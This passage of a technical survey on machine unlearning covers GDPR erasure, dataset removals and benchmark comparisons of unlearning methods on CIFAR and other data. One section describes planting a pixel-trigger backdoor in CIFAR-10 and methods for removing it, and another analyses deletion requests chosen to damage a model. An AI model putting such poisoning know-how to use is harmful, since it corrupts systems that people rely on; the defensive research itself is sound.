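Article 17 does not mention trained models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed them in Opinion 28/2024. National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* (2024) reports that the board adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024 in answer to questions from the Irish regulator. One question was whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The board answered that this depends on the model, and that the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it must be insignificant. If a classifier passes that test, its weights contain no personal data, so Article 17 does not apply to them.

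The opinion also covers models that a developer built with unlawfully processed data. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), a regulator may then impose a fine or a temporary limit on processing, or order the deletion of particular people's data, part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that a regulator might order retraining. None of these remedies is defined by a class label, though part of a dataset could happen to be a class. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, an article in a European law journal, notes that deletion may be technically complex for AI models.

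A classifier often has no class for the person who makes the request. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026) describes each training example as (x, i, t), where x is the input, i is the person it belongs to and t is the answer the model should learn. The forget set contains every example whose i is on the list of people to forget, and these examples can have any value of t. The paper also assumes that when a request arrives, the operator uses a smaller support set and the retained data rather than the complete original forget set. An organisation could be in that position if it responded to a request by erasing the photographs before updating the model.

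### Classes, people, sources and whole models

Well-known removals from datasets and image-recognition products have involved very different units:

| Year | Removal | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google stops Google Photos from using the label "gorilla" | Class |
| 2019 | ImageNet's maintainers remove 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people | Classes |
| 2020 | Google's Cloud Vision service stops labelling people "man" or "woman" | Classes |
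| 2020 | Researchers at MIT and New York University withdraw 80 Million Tiny Images | Whole dataset |
| 2021 | The US Federal Trade Commission orders Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete user data and the models built with them | People and whole models |
| 2024 | LAION removes 2,236 links to suspected child abuse images from LAION-5B | Individual images |
| 2025 | The Canadian Centre for Child Protection reports abuse images in a dataset used to build NudeNet | Individual images |
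| 2025 | Anthropic agrees to destroy book files that it had downloaded from two pirate libraries | Source |

Removing a whole category made sense when the category itself was the problem, as it was in ImageNet. ImageNet took its categories from a database of English nouns, and the nouns for people included slurs. No photograph deserves a slur as its label, so there was no need to search these categories for bad examples. The label defined exactly what to remove, as it does in the class-level test. However, the maintainers removed the categories only from the dataset, not from any trained model.

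In the two Google cases, Google Photos had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, and Cloud Vision had guessed people's gender from their appearance. People objected to the labels these products gave, so blocking the labels dealt with the complaint even if the model's features didn't change. The EU's AI Act creates a similar demand. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to infer an individual's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. A face classifier with such labels would have to lose them for everybody. These cases are good evidence that class-level forgetting is a realistic task, although most of them need only suppression.

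80 Million Tiny Images shows that removing a category can leave offensive images behind. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of this collection, whose images were tagged with nouns, including slurs. Its creators withdrew the whole collection instead of deleting only the offensive nouns. They said the images were too small and too numerous for anyone to be sure of finding all the offensive ones by inspection.

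Everalbum had kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. The Commission required it to delete those photographs, face data from users who had not agreed to face recognition, and the recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. Unlearning is meant for situations close to this one, since the complaint concerned identifiable people in a face recogniser, but the order required Everalbum to delete the models entirely. The Anthropic settlement, by contrast, covered the pirated copies but not the company's language models.

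Fan and colleagues used the NudeNet detector to count exposed body parts. The Canadian centre found more than 120 images of known victims in the NudeNet dataset of over 700,000 images. The complaint was about those images, not the detector's ability to recognise nudity.

The number of images found at LAION is also uncertain. Stanford researchers first reported the abuse material in 2023, and LAION later compared its links with lists from Stanford and child-protection organisations. This comparison could find only images that were already on those lists.

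### When only part of the bad material is known

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied what happens when a developer has found only some of the bad examples. Let M be all the bad training examples and F the ones that the developer has found. The share found is

α = |F| / |M|.

Unless α is 1, a model retrained without F still learns from the bad data in the rest of M, so an unlearning method that matched it perfectly would have the same fault. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also does not accept plain retraining as the gold standard here.

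Goel and colleagues tested two kinds of bad data. In the first, they turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and relabelled the images as airplanes. A network trained on them learns a backdoor and labels any image with the white pixels as an airplane. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, which made the network confuse the two. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the altered images and measured how often the network labelled new images from the affected group correctly.

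Retraining removed the backdoor when the developer had found all the poisoned images, but brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80%. At 80%, only 100 of the remaining 49,600 images are poisoned. For the cats and dogs, retraining improved steadily as the share found rose. SCRUB and fine-tuning did poorly on the backdoor, since both also train on the remaining images. Bad Teacher did poorly on both problems. It pushes the network towards random answers on the forget set, but here the network should give the right answer, so the zero accuracy sought for a deleted class would be a failure.

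Selective Synaptic Dampening was the exception, removing the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images (about 50). It compares how much each weight matters to the forget set with how much it matters to the rest, and weakens the weights with the highest ratio. It failed completely on the cats and dogs, where no ratio reached 200. For the backdoor, a few weights had ratios as high as 800. The backdoor, unlike the confusion, apparently depended on a small number of weights that the method could pick out. Even on the backdoor, the method lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

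Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on lymph node scans, which the network classifies by whether cancer is present. Most results were similar, but SCRUB did much better. It pushes the network away from the wrong label, which leaves only the right one when there are two labels.

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain why the share of bad data found matters more for some kinds of data than others. They rank bad data by regularity, meaning how much the examples have in common. Randomly mislabelled images have low regularity, so if some stay in the training set, the network may learn their wrong labels, but the damage does not spread to other images. Poisoned images share a visible pattern and a label, so a few missed ones are enough to teach the network the pattern again, and it then gives that label to every image with the pattern.

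On this scale, forgetting a class is a high-regularity task with a share of 100%. A developer with an incomplete list of explicit images probably also faces high regularity, since such images have a lot in common, but a much lower share. Schoepf and colleagues' reasoning suggests that this combination is the worst one for retraining. Success at forgetting a complete class is therefore weak evidence that a method would work for this developer.

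Schoepf and colleagues propose REM, a method that adds new neurons to the network. It first removes the bad data from the original part of the network, without training on the remaining images because some of those may also be bad. It then trains on the remaining images while steering any bad influence into the new neurons, and switches those neurons off. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, with 10% to 100% of the bad data known. REM was the only method that did well throughout. Potion, a successor to Selective Synaptic Dampening, handled poisoned images well but failed on random mislabelling.

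A complete list does not guarantee success either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the model's owner knew every poisoned image, but some methods still left most of the poison's effect. Two methods that move the boundaries between classes kept the model useful but left the attack's success rate close to 100%.

These experiments generously assume that the examples found are a random sample of the bad ones. That is reasonable if a developer inspects a random part of the dataset, but it fits LAION less well, because comparing links with existing lists favours images that investigators already know. New or unusual images would be missing from the forget set, and a method that learned only from the familiar ones might not make the model forget them.

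### Working from a few examples

Someone may also ask to remove a whole class but supply only a few of its images. Muizz and colleagues tested this with UnAct, which weakens the units that respond most strongly to the supplied images. They ran UnAct and two other methods with between one and all 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class, then checked whether each network had lost the entire class. The next table shows the distance from the retrained reference, which is the gap in forget accuracy plus the gap in retain accuracy. The second method is a version of Selective Synaptic Dampening that needs no labels.

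| Images supplied | Selective Synaptic Dampening | Label-free version | UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 89.9 | 67.1 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 33.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 25.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Selective Synaptic Dampening needed every image of the class, even though it also used the full training set to estimate which weights matter. With too few images, it ruined the network for some classes and left others almost intact. Muizz and colleagues then retuned its threshold for each number of images, using the retrained model as a guide, but the distance was still 87.5 with five images.

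The same method removed a backdoor using 50 of 500 poisoned images. Both results are believable, because a backdoor links one small pattern to one label, while a class such as "dog" involves many features that other animals share. A method's ability to work from a partial list therefore has to be tested on the kind of material to be removed.

The simple mask that Muizz and colleagues compared with UnAct came within 0.09 points of the reference without any images, so UnAct's result is weaker evidence than it seems that incomplete requests can be met. When the target matches a label, naming the label is enough to suppress it. Images matter more when they have to define the target, as with the mismatched concepts of Zhu and colleagues, or when the aim is to change the network's features. A linear probe could still separate the forgotten class after UnAct and the other methods, although it did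 almost as well on the retrained network.

Some methods do without a list of the original bad examples. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, assume that the training data are gone but that the developer has a small set of similar bad examples. Their method trains the model briefly on this set, which makes the fault worse, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

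θ′ = θ − λ (θ_worse − θ),

where θ stands for the original weights, θ_worse for the weights after the brief training, and λ for the size of the step. It nearly eliminated backdoors with little damage to the model. *SAP* starts instead from a small set of examples with low loss, which are probably labelled correctly, and uses them to limit the effect of the mislabelled ones. Both methods correct faults for which a right answer exists. They would need changes before they could remove a class, since a deleted class has no right label to return to.

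There is also a theoretical limit on unlearning with only the model and the examples to forget. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show that two datasets can produce the same trained model yet require very different models after the same deletion. For example, suppose a model stores only the largest number in its data. The sets {3, 9} and {8, 9} both produce 9. If someone deletes the 9, the first set should now give 3 and the second 8, but we can't tell from the stored model which set it came from. They prove lower bounds on the resulting error for several standard learning methods, and conclude that a model built for this kind of deletion may have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinary one, which is a problem if the purpose of deletion is privacy.

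### Requests that react to one another

Papers on unlearning usually treat the forget set as given, whether it is a class or a random sample. Cianfarani and Cohen ask how requesters choose what to delete. They distinguish requests by timing and coordination.

An adaptive requester can wait and see how the model changes after other deletions. In their example, Alice leaves her data in after trying a new language model. A few weeks and several updates later, the model starts to reproduce her personal information, so she asks for deletion. Bob, by contrast, has to decide before a company publishes a model's weights. The model reveals nothing about him at that point, so he makes no request. The company then processes everybody else's deletions and publishes a model that does reveal his information, and he has no remedy.

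This can happen because deleting some people's data affects the people whose data remains. Cianfarani and Cohen cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who removed the examples most exposed to membership inference and found that other examples became more exposed. They also point out that a guarantee proved for fixed requests can fail for adaptive ones. One example is the guarantee for SISA, a system that trains separate models on separate portions of the data so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them.

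In a collective removal request, the requesters share information. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a guild of romance authors that votes to withdraw all its members' books from a language model. By contrast, participants in a medical study who do not know one another can only make individual requests.

To measure how much coordination matters, they analyse a simple learner. The data come from several groups, and all members of a group have the same label. The learner memorises the label of each group it has seen and guesses between two labels for the others. Deleting members of a group therefore has no effect until the last one is deleted, which raises the error by half of that group's share of the population. A requester who wants to do as much damage as possible with k deletions should target groups that can be removed completely.

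Suppose there are two equally common groups with about 500 training examples each, and the requesters can delete 500 examples. Because group sizes vary randomly, each group has about a 1/2 chance of containing 500 or fewer. A collective requester knows the sizes and chooses the smaller group, so it fails only if both groups are too large and succeeds with probability 3/4. An individual requester has to guess and succeeds with probability 1/2. Each success raises the error by 1/4, so the expected damage is 3/16 for the collective and 1/8 for the individual, a ratio of 1.5. Waiting to see the effects of earlier deletions helped individuals much less in this setting. In the best case Cianfarani and Cohen found, the ratio was at least 1.064.

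They then trained a ResNet-18 on 25,000 images, half of CIFAR-10, and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. Test accuracy was 83.2% after random deletion. A second requester ranked the images by an approximate Shapley value, which measures how much an image adds to accuracy on average across all possible subsets of the data. Deleting the most valuable images first reduced accuracy to 81.6%, only slightly lower than with random deletion. When the requester recalculated the values after each batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

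The 19-point gap probably comes from the weakness of the fixed ranking, so it is not strong evidence that adaptive requests are dangerous. An image may have little value while many similar ones remain and a lot once they are gone, and a ranking made at the start cannot take that into account. Cianfarani and Cohen also prove that a group with full knowledge of the data gains nothing by waiting if the company retrains. The retrained model depends only on which images remain, so the group could work out the best set in advance.

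A group could do similar damage by deleting whole classes. Half of CIFAR-10 contains about 2,500 images per class, so 7,500 deletions would remove three classes and cap accuracy on the full test set at 70%. Seen this way, class-level forgetting is about the most coordinated request anyone could make, whereas requests under Article 17 come from individuals who usually know nothing about the rest of the dataset.

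The damage also depended on the unlearning method. Random relabelling produced a pattern similar to that of retraining. With SCRUB, accuracy fell little or not at all, even after 9,000 deletions. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that SCRUB may be more resistant to adaptive requests. But the retrained model, which is the reference for unlearning, did lose accuracy, so the SCRUB model did not match it. SCRUB may not have removed everything the model learned from the deleted images.

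They tested one network on one dataset and describe the results as a proof of concept. The individual version of the Shapley requester did worse than random deletion, which they attribute to a noisy estimate. The experiments therefore do not confirm the theoretical advantage of acting together.

### Five class requests in a row

Muizz and colleagues tested repeated requests by asking for the removal of one class, then another from the already altered network, and so on up to five. They repeated this with five different selections and orders of classes, using the settings for each method that had worked best for a single class. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on all the classes requested for removal so far, then accuracy on the remaining classes. "CIFAR-20" means the CIFAR-100 images with their 20 coarse labels, and SSD stands for Selective Synaptic Dampening.

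| Requests | CIFAR-10, SSD | CIFAR-10, UnAct | CIFAR-20, SSD | CIFAR-20, UnAct | CIFAR-100, SSD | CIFAR-100, UnAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 / 95.3 | 0.0 / 95.2 | 0.0 / 85.5 | 0.0 / 85.1 | 0.0 / 77.1 | 0.2 / 76.4 |
| 2 | 47.7 / 95.2 | 0.0 / 95.4 | 32.5 / 85.6 | 0.0 / 85.0 | 0.0 / 77.1 | 0.5 / 75.4 |
| 3 | 63.3 / 95.4 | 0.0 / 96.1 | 46.4 / 85.7 | 0.0 / 83.7 | 0.1 / 77.1 | 0.3 / 74.1 |
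| 4 | 71.0 / 95.5 | 0.1 / 96.4 | 56.2 / 85.7 | 0.4 / 80.4 | 0.1 / 77.2 | 0.3 / 73.0 |
| 5 | 76.1 / 95.3 | 0.3 / 96.6 | 62.1 / 85.7 | 1.2 / 70.1 | 0.5 / 77.1 | 0.5 / 70.8 |

On CIFAR-10, SSD had a perfect forget accuracy after the first request and then seems to have stopped working. If a network has forgotten one class completely and still recognises four others 95% of the time, its average over the five is

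(0 + 4 × 95) / 5 = 76%,

which is almost exactly the figure in the table. The calculation also fits the earlier rows.

The settings may explain this. SSD weakens a weight only if its importance ratio passes a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the best threshold for a single class was 8, and at 10 the method removed almost nothing. A small change in the network after the first edit could therefore have stopped SSD from removing any later class. On CIFAR-20, removal also dropped sharply just above the best setting. On CIFAR-100, where SSD handled all five requests, results changed gradually up to the highest threshold tested. Choosing a new threshold for each request might therefore help, but researchers who test only one request would not see that this is necessary.

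UnAct kept every requested class suppressed, and on CIFAR-10 it did so without harming the remaining classes. But on CIFAR-20, accuracy on the remaining classes fell slowly for three requests and then quickly, to 59.6% in the worst ordering of requests. On CIFAR-100 it fell by about 1.4 points per request. Muizz and colleagues offer two reasons: UnAct changes about ten times as many weights as SSD on CIFAR-100, and the units it weakens are less specific to one class when 100 classes share them.

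Removing five classes at once was harder than removing them one at a time. For the first set of CIFAR-10 classes, UnAct's forget accuracy was 0.4% after five separate requests and 84.3% after a single request for all five. SSD also failed on the combined request. At its CIFAR-10 settings, UnAct can weaken at most 120 of the 512 units in the last block per request, which is probably too few for five classes. Muizz and colleagues designed UnAct to remove one class at a time and did not adjust either method for this test.

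An organisation that receives many requests would also have trouble checking the result, because each new combination of forgotten classes needs its own retrained model for comparison. Muizz and colleagues had these models for only one of their five class orders. If a door camera that recognises 100 employees lost 1.4 points of accuracy for each person who left, it would be about 14 points worse after ten departures. Its owner would have to retrain it from time to time, and each retraining on the remaining employees' photographs would also remove anything the earlier edits had left in the weights.

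## Whether success on one class carries over to other data

The sixth premise is that success on one class predicts success on other classes, datasets and models, with little loss of accuracy on everything else. But a whole class may be unusually easy to remove, so the same method may work less well on other material. The method may also reduce accuracy on images that resemble the forgotten ones without lowering average accuracy enough for anyone to notice.

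### Trucks and random images

Khalil and colleagues compared six methods on both kinds of removal and found removing a class much easier. The table gives each method's distance from the retrained reference in percentage points, averaged over forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and the inverted membership score. NoT reverses the sign of the weights in an early layer and then fine-tunes. CoUn, their own method, trains on the kept images while letting the features of similar classes overlap a little, which draws forgotten images towards the classes they resemble.

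| Method | CIFAR-10, all trucks | CIFAR-10, random tenth | CIFAR-100, random tenth | CIFAR-100, random tenth, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.65 | 3.36 | 14.78 |
| Negative Gradient Plus | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.67 | 3.98 |
| ℓ1-sparsity | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.65 | 6.09 |
| SalUn | 0.01 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 4.03 |
| NoT | 0.00 | 0.30 | 2.79 | 9.20 |
| CoUn | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 3.80 |

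Even plain fine-tuning came within 0.04 points of retraining when the forget set was all the trucks, but it was 0.65 points away when the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-10. In the random test, a model that had hardly changed was only 3.83 points from retraining. Selective Synaptic Dampening produced that model, which still classified more than 99.9% of the deleted images correctly. Fine-tuning therefore left about a sixth of the gap it was supposed to close.

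Khalil and colleagues report class removal only for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, so only the first two columns are directly comparable. The distances in the other two are larger because the data is harder and, in the last column, the network is of a different kind. Fine-tuning also depended on long training here, since the much shorter version that Ding and colleagues used barely removed a class.

The methods score almost the same on the class test. NoT scores best on trucks, but with the vision transformer it is 9.2 points from retraining, and only fine-tuning does worse.

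The methods differ more in which wrong labels they produce. Khalil and colleagues also compared how often each model labelled the deleted trucks as trucks, automobiles, airplanes and ships. After all trucks were removed, the percentages for fine-tuning differed from those of the retrained network by an average of 0.65 points, and those for Negative Gradient Plus differed by 8.32. Negative Gradient Plus labelled only 43.6% of the trucks as automobiles, compared with 69.3% for the retrained network.

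An unchanged model would miss those percentages by about 49 points on average after class removal, but by only 1.1 points after random removal. Fine-tuning closed almost 99% of the gap for class removal and about 72% for random removal. Ordinary training easily makes the large change that forgetting a class requires, but it is hard to get the small change for random images exactly right.

### Entanglement between forgotten and kept images

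Khalil and colleagues attribute the difference to entanglement, which is how much the forgotten and kept examples overlap in the network's features. They take the idea from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, who define an entanglement score:

E = (V_R + V_F) / ½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_F − μ‖²).

V_R is the average squared distance of the kept images' features from their mean μ_R, and V_F is the same quantity for the forgotten images and their mean μ_F. The mean of all the features is μ. The score is high when both sets are spread out and their means are close together.

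A fully collapsed network, in which every image has exactly the features of its class mean, shows where a whole class falls on this scale. With ten classes and means of length one, V_F is 0, V_R is 80/81, and the centres of the two sets lie at distances of 1 and 1/9 from the overall mean. The score is

E = (80/81) / ½(1 + 1/81) ≈ 1.95.

For a random sample, the two centres nearly coincide, so the denominator is close to zero and the score is very large.

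To vary entanglement, Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by the distance of their features from the overall mean. They took 3,000 images from different stretches of the sorted list, which gave scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10. They then scored each unlearning method by

(1 − d_F)(1 − d_R)(1 − d_T),

where the three values of d are the differences from the retrained reference in forget, retain and test accuracy. A method that is off by 10 points on the forgotten images and by 2 on each of the others scores 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.86.

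Every method scored lower with high entanglement than with low entanglement, and random relabelling and SalUn did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because training the network to give a forgotten image a wrong label will also give that label to a kept image with nearly the same features.

None of these forget sets was a class. Even the least entangled scored 310, compared with about 2 for a class in the ideal network, so class removal lies far outside the range that Zhao and colleagues tested. Their result makes it plausible that low entanglement explains the easy removal of trucks. However, sorting images by distance may also make the forget sets differ in other ways, such as how typical their images are.

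*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier work, including that of Zhao and colleagues, varied the data or the method but not the model. Its experiments keep the data and method fixed and compare language models whose representations are entangled to different degrees. Unlearning did more collateral damage in the more entangled models, which supports the explanation, though in language models rather than image classifiers.

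### From one class to twenty

Zhou and colleagues tested whether success on one class extends to several. They removed between 1 and 20 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. None of the unlearning methods could use the kept images. The next table gives test accuracy on the kept classes and, in the last column, on the 20 forgotten classes. Influence Unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the deleted data and adjusts them accordingly.

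| Method | Kept classes, 1 removed | Kept classes, 10 removed | Kept classes, 20 removed | Forgotten classes, 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 77.6% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues | 76.6% | 77.6% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| Boundary Expand | 71.7% | 64.8% | 62.6% | 5.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 71.4% | 58.2% | 55.1% | 3.1% |
| Influence Unlearning | 71.0% | 37.6% | 43.8% | 20.2% |
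| Gradient ascent | 70.7% | 67.1% | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Random relabelling | 67.0% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 4.5% |
| SalUn | 59.7% | 53.8% | 62.3% | 6.1% |

The retrained network's accuracy rises because it has fewer classes to confuse. The method of Zhou and colleagues stays about one point below it throughout, so its success on one class carried over to twenty. For gradient ascent, the gap grew from 7 points to almost 40. SalUn ranked last of these methods with one class removed, but third with twenty removed, behind Boundary Expand and the method of Zhou and colleagues.

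Success on one class can fail to carry over partly because methods need different settings for different requests. When Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed as the number of classes grew, every method except their own either lost accuracy on the kept classes or forgot less. An operator who tuned a method on one class could therefore get a poor result on the next request without warning.

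Settings probably also explain why results differ so much between research groups. Ha and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, removed ten random CIFAR-100 classes from a ResNet-18. In Ha's group, accuracy on the kept classes was 17.3% after SalUn and 17.9% after random relabelling, compared with 53.8% and 60.0% in Zhou's. Boundary Expand did better in Ha's group, at 76.3% compared with 64.8%. The two groups drew different classes, but that could hardly explain gaps of about 40 points.

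Results also vary between networks. When Zhou and colleagues removed one class with Boundary Shrink, which pushes forgotten images across the nearest class boundary, accuracy on the kept classes was about 10 points lower than with retraining in a VGG network and 25 points lower in a Swin transformer. Their own method stayed within a point of retraining on every network they tested.

### Whether methods keep their rank

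Earlier results suggest that how well a method removes a whole class, compared with other methods, is a poor guide to how it will compare on other requests. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, PGU failed to remove a whole class but came closest to matching retraining when only part of a class was removed. Zhu and colleagues found that SCRUB went from best to worst when the model had coarser labels.

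Zhao and colleagues found similar reversals when they grouped images by how strongly the network had memorized them. The memorization score of image i is

m(i) = P(correct label when i is in the training data) − P(correct label when it is not),

taken over many training runs. For images with low scores, leaving the CIFAR-10 model unchanged worked about as well as any method, because retraining without them would hardly alter its predictions. Fine-tuning was best for medium scores and SalUn for high ones. On CIFAR-100, Negative Gradient Plus was best at every level.

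A real request would probably mix images from different levels, so Zhao and colleagues combined 1,000 images from each. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 0.85 on their measure and SalUn scored 0.73. Splitting the images by level and using the best method for each part scored 0.97.

Adding up the memorization scores of individual images does not predict the effect of deleting their whole class. A typical automobile image has a score near zero because the network can learn the same thing from thousands of others. Retraining without that one image barely changes the network's accuracy on it, but retraining without all 5,000 automobile images lowers that accuracy from nearly 100% to zero.

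*Deep Unlearn*, by Cadet and colleagues, is stronger evidence that rankings can hold across datasets and networks. They tested 18 methods on five datasets with a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, searching through 300 settings for each method and running each from ten starting points. Masked Small Gradients, an entry in the 2023 unlearning competition, was consistently among the best. The competition's top-ranked method was less reliable when they changed the data and the network.

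The benchmark by Cadet and colleagues lets a forget set be any subset much smaller than the training data, whether or not it is a class. Its ranking of methods is therefore a weak guide to how well they remove a class, and results on class removal may be a weak guide to how well they remove other data. Cadet and colleagues found that fine-tuning was a reliable baseline and that gradient ascent did consistently poorly. In the experiments of Golatkar and colleagues, however, gradient ascent matched a retrained model's error on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class, while brief fine-tuning did not.

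In *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, Wu and Lim (2026) directly compare different kinds of forget set. They use language models as classifiers that read a bank customer's message and assign a probability to each of 77 possible intents. They delete either a random 5% of the training messages, selected clusters of similar messages within an intent, or every message for four intents. In each case they measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original model's probabilities and the retrained model's, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

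Across 20 models, the median divergence on the deleted messages was 0.035 for random messages, 0.150 for clusters and 0.477 for whole intents, and the order was the same in every model. In the one model trained repeatedly on the same data, the effect of random deletion was at most about twice the difference between runs. As with images, the effect of removing a whole class is much easier to measure than the effect of removing random messages.

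However, the target accuracy on a deleted class was sometimes above zero. Wu and Lim kept the names of the deleted intents among the answer options, and their main retrained model used those names to classify between 21% and 32% of the deleted messages correctly. When they replaced the names with meaningless codes, its accuracy on those messages dropped to zero.

On the first set of four deleted intents, gradient ascent brought the model 0.332 closer to the retrained one. Only SimNPO, a method designed to make forgetting more stable, did better, at 0.359. Over nine combinations of training seed and deleted intents, SimNPO averaged 0.337, but gradient ascent averaged 0.114, the smallest gain of the four methods tested that way. An experiment on one set of classes with one seed would have been misleading about gradient ascent.

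SimNPO's success did not carry over reliably either. With the same settings, it moved the model away from the retrained reference on one set of intents from CLINC150, a dataset of 150 intents in ten subject areas. After retuning, the average gain across 48 intents was 0.022, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.090, so SimNPO may have had no benefit on average. Wu and Lim made their main comparison of methods only on whole intents, so the ranking might differ for random messages.

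### How an average hides damage

Suppose a classifier has 100 equally common classes and forgets one of them. If one of the 99 kept classes loses 40 points and the other 98 lose nothing, retain accuracy, which averages over all 99, falls by

40 / 99 ≈ 0.4 points.

In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Khalil and colleagues, the retrained network's test accuracy varied by about a quarter of a point from run to run, so someone could easily attribute a 0.4-point drop in a single run to chance. The same total loss across classes would lower the average by 4.4 points over CIFAR-10's nine kept classes and by 0.04 points over ImageNet's 999.

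Forgetting a class is most likely to damage the classes close to it. Ha and colleagues ranked kept images by how close their features were to the mean of the forgotten class, and looked at the nearest 2%, 5% and 10%. Many methods had high overall accuracy on kept images but lost more accuracy on these nearest ones. They call this over-unlearning, a form of collateral forgetting.

Checking the nearest kept images requires the kept data, which an operator may no longer have. Ha and colleagues therefore propose a measure that uses only altered versions of the forgotten images:

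OU@ε = average over x′ of D(p̃(x′), p_u(x′)).

Each x′ is a forgotten image changed slightly, by at most ε in any pixel, in the direction that most increases the original model's loss. This moves it towards the boundary with another class. Here p̃(x′) are the original model's probabilities for x′, with the forgotten class set to zero and the rest rescaled, p_u(x′) are the unlearned model's probabilities, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

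Suppose the original model gives an altered automobile a probability of 0.50 for "automobile", 0.40 for "truck" and 0.10 for "ship". The target is 0.80 for "truck" and 0.20 for "ship". A model that confidently predicts "frog" has forgotten automobiles, but it gets a high OU@ε because it no longer classifies images near the trucks as trucks.

The table gives results for ε = 0.03, with one class removed from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100. Spotter is the method Ha and colleagues propose.

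| Model | CIFAR-10, accuracy on kept classes | CIFAR-10, OU@ε | CIFAR-100, accuracy on kept classes | CIFAR-100, OU@ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 94.7% | 0.238 | 76.3% | 0.255 |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues | 94.0% | 0.122 | 73.5% | 0.241 |
| Boundary Expand | 93.5% | 0.096 | 76.3% | 0.004 |
| Random relabelling | 91.4% | 0.156 | 17.9% | 0.445 |
| SalUn | 89.1% | 0.166 | 17.3% | 0.448 |
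| Gradient ascent | 81.4% | 0.327 | 12.6% | 0.531 |
| Spotter | 94.0% | 0.023 | 75.9% | 0.031 |

Unlearning has not damaged the retrained reference, which has the best accuracy on the kept classes, yet its OU@ε on CIFAR-10 is higher than that of every other model in the table except the one altered by gradient ascent. OU@ε compares each model with the rescaled original, and a retrained network differs from that for good reasons. For example, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the retrained network favours similar classes more strongly. A high OU@ε therefore means that the model has changed near the forgotten class, which may or may not be harmful.

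Spotter's low values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Spotter trains the model to match the same rescaled probabilities on altered images. Its effect on other methods is more convincing. When Ha and colleagues added Spotter to SalUn, accuracy on the kept classes rose from 89.1% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.3% to 48.3% on CIFAR-100.

### Removing half the couches

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) avoid the problem with OU@ε by using the retrained model as the reference for every image, so they count only damage that retraining would have avoided. In a first experiment, they removed the digit 9 from MNIST with gradient ascent and with random relabelling. With both methods, the digits whose features were closest to those of the 9s lost the most accuracy compared with retraining.

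Dolgova and Stich's main experiments remove only part of a class, so some of the kept images are as close as possible to the forgotten ones. They deleted 50% or 90% of the 500 training photographs of couches in CIFAR-100, leaving 250 or 50, and applied each method to a ResNet-56. The average distance in the table covers the same four measures that Khalil and colleagues used. Local Teacher Distillation is Dolgova and Stich's own method.

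| Method | Average distance, 50% deleted | Accuracy on kept couches, 50% deleted | Average distance, 90% deleted | Accuracy on kept couches, 90% deleted | Accuracy on deleted couches, 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0 | 99.7% | 0 | 98.8% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.2 | 95.2% | 24.7 | 92.0% | 60.2% |
| Random relabelling | 12.2 | 88.2% | 10.7 | 68.0% | 46.4% |
| SalUn | 10.6 | 81.2% | 9.4 | 58.8% | 40.0% |
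| Gradient ascent | 7.7 | 66.6% | 7.6 | 32.4% | 24.8% |
| Influence Unlearning | 6.6 | 74.6% | 2.9 | 17.6% | 19.2% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 2.4 | 97.4% | 2.7 | 75.6% | 11.4% |

With 90% of the couches deleted, Influence Unlearning was 2.9 points from retraining on average. But the resulting model recognised only 17.6% of the couches it was supposed to keep, compared with 98.8% after retraining. Its accuracy was almost the same on kept and deleted couches, so it had in effect forgotten the whole class. Among the five older methods in the table, the closer a method came to retraining on average, the lower its accuracy on the kept couches.

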